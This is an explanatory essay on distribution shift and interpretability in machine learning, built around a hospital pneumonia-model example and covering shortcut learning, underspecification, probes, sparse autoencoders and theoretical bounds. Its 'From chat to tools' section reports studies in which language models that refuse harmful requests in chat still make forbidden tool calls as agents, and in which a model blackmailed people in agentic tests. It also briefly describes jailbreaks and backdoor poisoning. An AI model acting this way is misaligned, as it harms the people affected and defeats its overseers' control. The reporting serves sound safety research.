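# Reliability under distribution shift and built-in interpretability as design requirements for AI systems

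## What do distribution shift and interpretability mean?

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its output. AI safety researchers hold that a well-designed system should keep working when circumstances change, and that the people responsible for its decisions should be able to find out the reasons for them.

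Suppose a company trains a model at one hospital to estimate, from a chest X-ray and a few items in the patient's record, the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The model does well on other patients from the same hospital, and a second hospital buys it. The second hospital has a different scanner, older patients and more pneumonia. The model flags a patient there who looks healthy to the doctor on duty. She needs to know whether the model is as accurate at her hospital as it was at the first, which is a question about distribution shift, and what in this patient's data produced the flag, which is a question about interpretability.

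### What training optimises

Write $x$ for an input (the X-ray and the record), $y$ for the correct output or label (pneumonia or not), and $f(x)$ for the model's prediction. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

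$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Statisticians treat the training examples as independent draws from a joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. If the cases in use come from that same distribution (if they are "in-distribution"), the average loss on fresh examples is a fair forecast of the loss to come. If they come from another one, they are out-of-distribution, or OOD, and the forecast has no such backing. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the expected loss in use as a sum:

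$$R_{\text{use}}(f) = R_{\text{train}}(f) + \Delta(f).$$

Here $\Delta(f)$ is the increase in expected loss when the distribution changes. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between the average loss on the training sample and the expected loss $R_{\text{train}}$, but not $\Delta(f)$, and nothing in the training procedure above reduces $\Delta(f)$.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any case in which $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. That covers a great deal, so researchers split the joint distribution into factors and ask which of them moved. There are two ways to split it:

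$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the rule that links an input to its label. $P(y)$ is how common each label is, and $P(x \mid y)$ is what cases with a given label look like. The table follows Zhao's scheme, with examples from the second hospital.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
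| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | Patients are older, but a given X-ray and record mean what they meant before |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Pneumonia is more common, but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | Nothing in particular | Doctors apply a stricter definition of pneumonia, so the same X-ray gets a different label |
| Subpopulation shift | The mix of groups | The rule for the task | Intensive-care patients make up half of all cases, up from one in twenty |

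Label shift can change the probability that a patient has a disease even when the X-ray finding is the same. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. At the first hospital 5% of patients have pneumonia, so by Bayes' rule a patient with the shadow has it with probability $0.04/(0.04+0.095)$, about 30%. At the second hospital 30% of patients have pneumonia, and the probability rises to about 77%. The shadow is equally common among patients with pneumonia at both hospitals, and among patients without it, but a model that learned the first figure would badly underestimate the second. The rows of the table therefore overlap, since a change in $P(y)$ has altered $P(y \mid x)$ too. In a more severe form, open-set label shift, the correct label for some cases did not exist in training. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu,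 Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the links between the two fields, gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a monkey and has to answer "cat" or "dog".

Subpopulation shift, a change in the mix of groups a model is used on, can raise the model's overall error rate even when its error rate on each group stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 2% of ordinary patients and 40% of intensive-care patients. At a hospital where one patient in twenty is in intensive care, the overall error rate is 3.9%, which looks acceptable. At a hospital where half the patients are in intensive care, it is 21%. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which is 60% at both hospitals.

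Zhao warns against naming a shift without checking that the part supposed to stay the same really does, which can be hard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that the assumption behind covariate shift, a constant $P(y \mid x)$, is strong and untestable, because a deployed system usually has few or no correct labels to test it against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, notes that the distribution of inputs can stay the same while the relationship between inputs and labels changes. For example, a hospital that adopts a new definition of pneumonia still gets the same kinds of X-rays, but the correct labels for some of them change.

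### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Researchers also divide shifts into diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the system receives kinds of input that were absent from training, while the rule linking input to output stays the same. Liu and colleagues describe a classifier that is trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles and then has to recognise those objects in paintings. At the hospital, a new scanner might produce images with a contrast that no training image had.

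Training data alone cannot guarantee good performance under diversity shift, as Zhao briefly proves. Let $A$ be a region of inputs with no probability in training and some probability in use. Suppose two worlds agree on every label outside $A$ and disagree on every label inside it. Both produce the same training data, so a learning algorithm cannot distinguish them, and whatever model it returns will be wrong on $A$ in at least one of them. Good performance therefore always depends on an assumption from outside the data about how the rule extends to $A$. That assumption may be perfectly sensible, such as that a chair in a painting is still a chair.

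In a correlation shift, an association between a feature and the label that held in training weakens, vanishes or reverses in use. In Zhao's toy model, the input has two parts, $x = (x_{\text{core}}, x_{\text{spur}})$. The label is always the sign of $x_{\text{core}}$, while $x_{\text{spur}}$ agrees with the label with a probability $p$ that differs from place to place. In the hospital example, $x_{\text{core}}$ could be the shadow in the lung and $x_{\text{spur}}$ a mark that portable scanners leave on the image. If the first hospital uses its portable scanner mainly on very ill patients, the mark is associated with pneumonia, and $p$ might be, say, 0.95. At a hospital where $p$ is 0.5, the accuracy of a model that relies only on the mark drops from 95% to 50%. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, like the mark, is a shortcut or spurious feature.

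In the toy model, the label depends on $x_{\text{core}}$ alone at both hospitals, so $P(y \mid x)$ for the whole input stays the same and, by the table above, this is a covariate shift. But $P(y \mid x_{\text{spur}})$ does change, so a model that uses only the mark is affected as if the labeling rule itself had changed. Liu and colleagues base their formal definition on this distinction between features that keep a constant relationship with the label in every environment and features that do not. The harm a shift does depends on which features the model relies on, and interpretability is needed to identify them.

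It also follows that a shift can be harmless. A model that uses only the shadow performs just as well when the marks change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a difference between distributions does not by itself show that a system will fail, and that no general rule links a greater distance between them to a greater risk of catastrophe.

A system can also cause its own distribution shift. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions, calls this auto-induced distribution shift. It gives the example of a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes and so changes the data it will later work on.

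### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone chooses in order to cause an error. An attacker might alter an X-ray by an amount too small for a radiologist to notice, and pick the alteration precisely because it flips the model's answer. A change of scanner has no such aim. The difference shows in the quantity that each problem asks a designer to keep small. Under distribution shift it is an expected loss over the cases that turn up. Against an attacker who may add any alteration $\delta$ up to a size $\varepsilon$, it is the worst loss within reach:

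$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y).$$

For language models, the familiar adversarial input is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model give help it should refuse. Ji and colleagues, like many writers, use "robustness" to cover both adversarial inputs and distribution shift. But a guarantee against small deliberate alterations is little evidence that a model will handle data from a new scanner, and a model that does handle it may still be vulnerable to attack.

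Distribution shift and deliberate attacks can overlap. Spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, and when enough of them do it, the overall distribution of mail shifts. Liu and colleagues point to a closer relation in backdoor attacks, where an attacker plants a pattern in the training data next to a chosen label, so that the trained model gives that label whenever the pattern appears. Statistically, the planted pattern is a spurious feature like the scanner's mark, except that someone put it there on purpose.

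### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

A model is interpretable if a person can read its own computation, or a stated part of it, as the reason for its output. *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* (2026), a review article, lists linear models, decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems as the standard cases. For example, a scoring system for pneumonia might give three points for a shadow on the lung, two for fever and one for age over 65, and flag any patient with four points or more. A 70-year-old with a shadow and no fever scores four. The doctor can redo the sum and see that a patient ten years younger would not have been flagged. She may disagree with the age rule, but she knows that it decided the case. Readability is a matter of degree, and a decision tree with ten thousand branches would be too large for the doctor to read.

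A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished model's output that a separate method produces after training. A widely used method of this type is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain the output for one patient, LIME makes many altered copies of that patient's data, with some features switched off, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results,

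$$\hat{f}(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the explanation: a large positive one marks a feature that pushed the output up. The model itself never computed this formula. LIME built it to imitate the model in the neighbourhood of one patient.

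Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. The points in the scoring system are faithful by construction, because they are the computation. A post-hoc explanation can be more or less faithful, so someone has to check it, for instance by changing the feature it names and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The case for building interpretability in starts from this possible gap between explanation and computation.

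An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. A heat map that highlights the shadow on the lung will satisfy most doctors, even if the model actually relied on the scanner's mark. A faithful explanation can also reveal that the model had a terrible reason for its answer. Here it would identify the mark, and the doctor would be better off knowing that the model had relied on it.

Much of the literature uses "interpretability" for all of this. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines it as how well people can understand the reasoning behind a model's output, and Liu and colleagues use it for any explanation or presentation of a model's behaviour in terms that humans understand. A scoring system and a heat map both fit these definitions, so readers can't tell from the word "interpretable" which of the two a system provides.

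### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Image classifiers and language models are neural networks, which nobody can read the way the doctor reads a score. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers an intermediate layer outputs for a given input are called activations. For one X-ray, they might be a list $h$ of a thousand numbers, all unlabeled.

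Most current language models are transformers, networks that split text into word-like pieces called tokens and keep a list of activations for each token. At every layer, an operation called attention mixes a weighted share of other tokens' activations into each token's own. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To find out whether the activations carry information about the scanner, they collect $h$ for many X-rays, note which scanner took each image, and fit something like

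$$\hat{q} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the estimated probability that the image came from the portable scanner, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters. If the probe does well on new images, the information is there for the taking. Whether the network uses it is a separate matter. A network can carry the identity of the scanner in its activations and ignore it in its diagnosis, so researchers who want to know about use have to intervene, for example by removing the direction $w$ from $h$ and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

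A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such list. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It computes

$$z = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and in a common version its training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

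The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations. The second penalises the sum of the entries of $z$, which drives most of them to zero. The dictionary is usually much larger than $h$ (it might have tens of thousands of entries for a thousand activations), but each input switches on only a few entries. Researchers then look at the inputs that switch a given entry on most strongly and try to name it, for example "portable scanner".

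The copy $\hat{h}$ is never exact, so the dictionary misses some of what the network computes. The names are also human guesses, which may fit the strongest examples and fail on the rest. Probes and SAEs used this way on finished networks are post-hoc tools, and their explanations, like LIME's, may not be faithful to the network.

### How the two demands came to be named together

In 2016, robustness to distribution shift and interpretability were not yet treated as a pair. Amodei and colleagues, then mostly at Google and OpenAI, set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, including robustness to distributional change. They wanted a model to often perform well on a new distribution and to detect when it was performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or ask a human. They worried about models failing silently. Some of them had seen speech recognisers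 trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, often with high confidence in the wrong transcription, and they imagined a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no human looks at the case. They mention transparency, which they describe as understanding what complicated systems are doing, in a single line near the end of the paper, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy, fairness and security.

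In 2023, Ji and colleagues named four objectives of alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They describe these as intermediate objectives that serve alignment, not as ends in themselves. They include interpretability because tests of behaviour can miss dishonesty, so someone also needs to examine a system's internal reasoning. Their concern with distribution shift covers accuracy and also whether a system that behaved as intended in training will still do so afterwards. They cite agents trained on the video game CoinRun, which often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin once researchers had moved it. The agents were still skilled at the game but pursued the wrong goal. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* adopted the same four objectives a year later, and *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* treats the three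 items in its title as linked priorities, partly in response to the White House's AI Action Plan.

Liu and colleagues propose a connection between reliability under distribution shift and interpretability. They argue that to withstand a correlation shift, a model should separate the features whose relationship with the label is stable from those whose relationship varies, and predict from the stable ones. This separation is a form of disentangled representation, in which each internal variable responds to one underlying factor in the data and hardly at all to the others. Since they count disentanglement as a kind of interpretability, a method that achieves the separation would serve both aims.

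This is a narrower sense of interpretability than the doctor's. A network could keep the shadow and the scanner's mark in separate variables that mean nothing to her. The evidence for the separation is also indirect, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For most of the methods they review, it consists of accuracy on out-of-distribution data or pictures of what the network attends to, and few measure how cleanly the two sets of features are separated.

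## Why do models that pass their tests fail in use?

Developers usually set aside a random part of the cases they have collected, train a model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. Because the split is random, the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and a high score on them does not predict accuracy on cases from a different distribution. Sometimes a model scores well because it relies on a feature that later causes it to fail.

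### A worked example

In the previous section's toy model, the shadow in the lung perfectly predicted pneumonia. Suppose now that the shadow matches the label in only 90% of cases at every hospital. The portable scanner's mark still matches the label in 95% of cases at the first hospital and 50% at the second. One model relies only on the shadow, and another relies only on the mark.

| | Held-out test at the first hospital | Use at the second hospital |
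|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | 90% | 90% |
| Mark model | 95% | 50% |

A developer who relies on the held-out test will choose the mark model, which scores five points higher there but forty points lower at the second hospital. A larger held-out set would only make her more confident in the choice, because the five-point lead is real.

Giving the model both features doesn't solve the problem. If the two features' errors are independent, the features conflict in 14% of training cases ($0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90$), and the mark is right in 68% of those cases ($0.095/0.14$). The most accurate rule at the first hospital is therefore to follow the mark and ignore the shadow. At the second hospital, the features conflict in half of all cases, and the shadow is right in 90% of those cases.

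### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer predicted the answer, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape.

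At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People take shape to be the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures shows that it is. The network's design also mattered. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have used location in this way.

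Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real case much like the hospital example. A classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could score reasonably well by combining the hospital's identity with its pneumonia rate.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove shortcuts. If most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, most will also stand on grass in a larger set collected the same way, and a network can keep using the grass to recognise the cow.

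### Underspecification

If the mark agreed with the label in 90% of training cases instead of 95%, the two models would tie on the held-out test. Training could then produce either one, depending on something as incidental as the random seed, the number the software uses to generate a network's starting parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They argue that developers treat such models as interchangeable, even though the models may behave very differently in use.

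To test this, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. On held-out photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on artificially damaged versions of the photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the damaged images.

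Underspecification explains why the copies differed, but not most of their loss of accuracy. All fifty lost more than fifty points on pixelated images, and choosing the best seed would have recovered only a few of those points. The differences in accuracy also depended on the type of shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. But the copies still made different errors. Any two disagreed on an average of 51% of those pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

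The medical results are closer to the doctor's situation. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Performance varied more among the copies on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, so chance explains some of the variation, but a statistical test suggested that it does not explain all of it.

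Shortcut learning and underspecification overlap, since an underspecified procedure may return a model that uses a shortcut. They differ in how much avoiding the shortcut lowers the test score. In the original example, a developer who requires the model to use the shadow loses five points on the held-out test. If the two models score the same, she loses no points, but she still has to know that the shadow is the feature to require.

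### Measuring the failure

The simplest measure is the drop from in-distribution to OOD accuracy, which is 45 points for the mark model and zero for the shadow model. The drop has to be reported with the OOD accuracy itself, because the drop alone can mislead. A model that guesses at random also has a drop of zero, and part of a drop may come from cases that are harder for any model, such as blurred X-rays.

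Worst-group accuracy can expose a shortcut without any data from the second hospital. Suppose the developer sorts the first hospital's cases by whether the mark agrees with the label. The mark disagrees in 5% of them, and the mark model gets all of those wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 90% for the shadow model. But she can do this only if she already suspects the mark and has a record of which images carry it.

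A common benchmark of this type, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird. *Spawrious* (2023) introduced harder image sets, partly because one training method had already reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It also criticizes such benchmarks for linking each shortcut to one label, when in real data many backgrounds may be linked to many classes. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark could do poorly on another, and advises practitioners to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

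Many researchers study shifts that arise in practice using WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue slides from a hospital not included in the training data (Camelyon17), identifying animals in pictures from new camera traps (iWildCam) and classifying land use in satellite images taken after the training images (FMoW). On every dataset, models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and the methods then available for handling shift did not close the gap.

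A held-out test can be informative even when accuracy drops sharply under distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models on variants of ImageNet and on other tasks, including the animal and satellite images from WILDS. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had higher OOD accuracy too, and the relationship was nearly linear across network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt found a similar relationship in 2023 with TableShift, a benchmark of fifteen yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data from fields such as health care, finance and education. The drop in accuracy on TableShift was strongly related to how much the label proportions had changed.

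The line also provides a yardstick. Suppose it shows that models with 85% accuracy at the first hospital usually get 70% at the second. A model that gets 85% at the first and 76% at the second is six points above the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues, who proposed this measure in 2020, call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big),$$

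where $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models. A model can improve its OOD accuracy by becoming better at the task in general, and effective robustness is zero if that is all it has done.

This linear relationship does not hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found a weaker one on the tissue slides of Camelyon17 and on some artificial image corruptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports inverse relationships on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, among models that differed in random seed and length of training. The paper attributes this to data that contain both robust and spurious features, as in the worked example, where switching from the shadow to the mark gains five points at the first hospital and loses forty at the second. If the relationship is inverse, a developer who chooses the version with the best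 held-out score may get the one that performs worst in use.

Errors in the labels can have the same effect. In experiments on coloured digits and satellite images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a positive relationship between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on shifted data when few training labels were wrong, and a negative one when many were. With the satellite images, the relationship stayed positive if training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

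These findings are compatible. Held-out accuracy is often a good guide to OOD accuracy when models range from poor to excellent, but it is almost no help in predicting OOD differences among fifty ResNet-50s that score within a fraction of a point of each other. A developer choosing between near-final versions of one model is usually comparing similarly close scores.

### Older benchmarks and pretrained models

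Developers first train many current models on a huge general collection of data, a step called pretraining, and then adapt them to particular tasks. This undermines older benchmarks that, for example, train a model on photographs and test it on sketches. A model pretrained on the web has probably already seen many sketches, so the test may not be out-of-distribution for it.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined this with CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. They measured the distances between domains in standard benchmarks and found that those within one benchmark cluster closely together. For a harder test, they trained CLIP further on ImageNet and ran it on 33 other datasets, scoring each by how much it differed from ImageNet. CLIP performed clearly worse on the more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between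 distance and performance. A score based on the images alone hardly predicted performance (−0.10), while one based on the class names predicted it much better (−0.61). Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliar categories and not just from images that look unfamiliar.

Son and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a benchmark of clip art, sketches, paintings and similar images, because retraining CLIP without the suspect data would be extremely expensive. CLIP's accuracy fell from 64% to 53% on the clip art and from 58% to 46% on the sketches. Existing methods for adapting CLIP while keeping it robust then did significantly worse. However, average accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 51% to 46%, so some of the later failures may come from general damage to the model.

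### Detectors of AI-written text

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to distinguish human from machine-written text. Schools and journals might want to use such a detector. When the test texts came from the same benchmark as the training texts, this simple detector equalled or beat most of the specialised detectors they compared it with, so a weak model doesn't fully explain its failures on other texts.

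The next table shows the share of machine-written texts that the detectors caught at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE cover a mix of subjects.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
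| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

One detector caught nearly every machine-written peer review but only about one in thirty machine-written texts in MAGE. Detectors sometimes worked well on other datasets, though. The MIRAGE detector did better on peer reviews than on its own benchmark, and the MAGE detector caught 89.6% of machine-written texts in a separate collection of early ChatGPT answers.

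In a milder test, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten subject areas and tested them on the tenth, with the same text generators throughout. They also computed AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. It averaged a high 0.93, but at the 1% threshold the detectors caught only 59% of machine-written texts.

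The detectors were also overconfident. They gave nearly every text a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% of being machine-written, but only 69% of these extreme predictions were correct. Of 5,000 human texts from the unseen subject areas, 60.4% received a probability of at least 95%. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a human text gets 96% and a machine-written one gets 99%, the order is right, but a teacher who relies on the detector will wrongly accuse the student who wrote the first text.

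Even when trained on several benchmarks at once, the detectors performed far worse on a benchmark they had not seen than they did in distribution. A combined method that included a few labelled examples from the new area raised performance from 59% to 69%.

### From chat to tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training takes place in ordinary chat. Many models now also work as agents that call tools, such as a function that sends a bank transfer, and act on the results. The input then includes tool descriptions, and the output can be an action. If a model's refusals depend on features of chat, it may not refuse an equally harmful request when it works as an agent.

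Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a gap of this kind in its own training. *Teaching Claude why* reports that most of the alignment training for Claude 4 used chat data without tool use. That had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but it was not enough for tests involving blackmail, in which the model acted as an agent. Anthropic considered whether its training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, and concluded that the behaviour was largely due to gaps in the training, because the model fell back on tendencies from pretraining in the new situations. Later work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes substantial progress on these tests, but still found concerning behaviour across a broader range of simulated deployments.

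Outside researchers have found that models can refuse a harmful request in text and still attempt forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed this in tests of six leading models across six regulated fields, including 219 cases in which the developer's standing instructions stressed safety. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports many more violations when models had tools, on prompts they had refused in a text-only setting.

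The most detailed figures come from Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote matched versions of each harmful request, some for chat and some for a model with tools, and checked the tool calls against twenty forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data. Their main measure is how often a model that refused a request in chat made an unsafe call when given the matching request with tools. Across five open-weight models, this rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, nearly the highest share of the five, so its chat results alone would have been misleading about its safety with tools.

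A model can also look safe because it seldom uses tools. This partly explains why Command R looked safer than Qwen. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the share of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The tool versions named specific tools while the chat versions did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of adding tools from the effect of changing the wording. None of the five models was at the frontier, and a stronger model might do better or worse. But *Mind the GAP* found the same pattern in six frontier models, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to small ones.

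Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' activations. In each model they identified a direction along which harmful and harmless chat requests differed. Activations along this direction were weaker in the tool setting in four of the five models, and weak activation predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring the activation to its level in the chat setting prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool. A weakened refusal signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

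A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still make the harmful tool call in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examined seven open-weight models and found that 33.6% of their harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. Training the models to refuse in text sometimes reduced these calls too, but this was a pilot with one random seed per model, and the same recipe did not work cleanly for all of them.

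Better behaviour can also carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and jailbreaks. The methods were tuned on three to five benchmarks per problem, and the leading method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Tuning on a single benchmark did not produce this result. We would expect this difference from underspecification, because a shortcut that passes one test is less likely to pass five different ones. The trained models were small, however, mostly with two to four billion parameters.

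### What theory allows

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a model can do after a shift in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that training could return, and let the loss be the share of wrong answers. Then for any model $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_{\text{use}}(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + D + \lambda.$$

The first term, $R_{\text{train}}(f)$, is the model's expected error on the training distribution, which the held-out test estimates.

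The second is a distance between the two distributions:

$$D = \max_{g, g' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| P_{\text{use}}(g(x) \neq g'(x)) - P_{\text{train}}(g(x) \neq g'(x)) \big|.$$

$D$ is based on the two models whose rate of disagreement changes most between the first hospital and the second. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals are, in principle, enough to estimate $D$.

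The third term is the best joint error, the lowest total error that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves on the two distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \big[ R_{\text{train}}(g) + R_{\text{use}}(g) \big].$$

If the second hospital defines pneumonia so differently that no single model is accurate at both, $\lambda$ is large. Calculating $\lambda$ requires correct labels from the second hospital, which the developer usually lacks.

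To prove the bound, let $g^*$ be the model with the lowest joint error. Whenever $f$ is wrong in use, either $g^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_{\text{use}}(f) \le R_{\text{use}}(g^*) + P_{\text{use}}(f \neq g^*)$. By the definition of $D$, their disagreement in use exceeds their disagreement in training by at most $D$. In training, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most $R_{\text{train}}(f) + R_{\text{train}}(g^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

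Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the shadow model and the mark model. They disagree in 14% of cases at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so $D$ is 0.36. The shadow model has the lowest joint error, $0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20$, so $\lambda$ is 0.20. The bound for the mark model is $0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61$, and its error in use is 0.50. The bound for the shadow model is $0.10 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.66$, and its error in use is 0.10. The bound holds for both models but is lower for the one that does worse in use, because $D$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every model in $\mathcal{H}$ and only the training error differs. The bound can reassure a developer if $D$ and $\lambda$ are both small, but she can't use it to decide which feature to trust.

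Zhao's two worlds agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, which shows why no training method can do well under every possible shift. Any answer about an unfamiliar X-ray is right in exactly half of the ways the world might label it. Averaged over those possibilities, every method therefore scores 50% on such inputs, the same as random guessing. A method that does better than chance under some shifts must do worse than chance under others. Theorists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

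The same holds for correlation shifts. Suppose a third hospital uses new imaging software that hides many lung shadows, so the shadow agrees with the label in only 50% of cases. The hospital still reserves its portable scanner for very ill patients, and the scanner's mark agrees with the label in 95% of cases. The model that failed at the second hospital now performs better than the other model. The training data from the first hospital are the same whether the models are used at the second hospital or the third, so no method can determine from those data alone which feature to drop.

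In practice, some shifts are more likely than others, and people often know something about the ones they will meet. A radiologist, for example, knows that a mark left by the scanner is not a sign of pneumonia. Training data from several hospitals can supply some of the same information if those hospitals differ in the ways the next one will.

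## Which training methods help under shift, and by how much?

Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training examples, is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Most methods for distribution shift replace that average with another objective. Each relies on an assumption about how the next hospital will differ from the first, and some need information the developer may not have, such as which images carry the scanner's mark.

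### Importance weighting

Suppose the developer has unlabelled X-rays and records from the second hospital. She can estimate how much more common each kind of input is there, and weight her training cases to match:

$$\hat{R}_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

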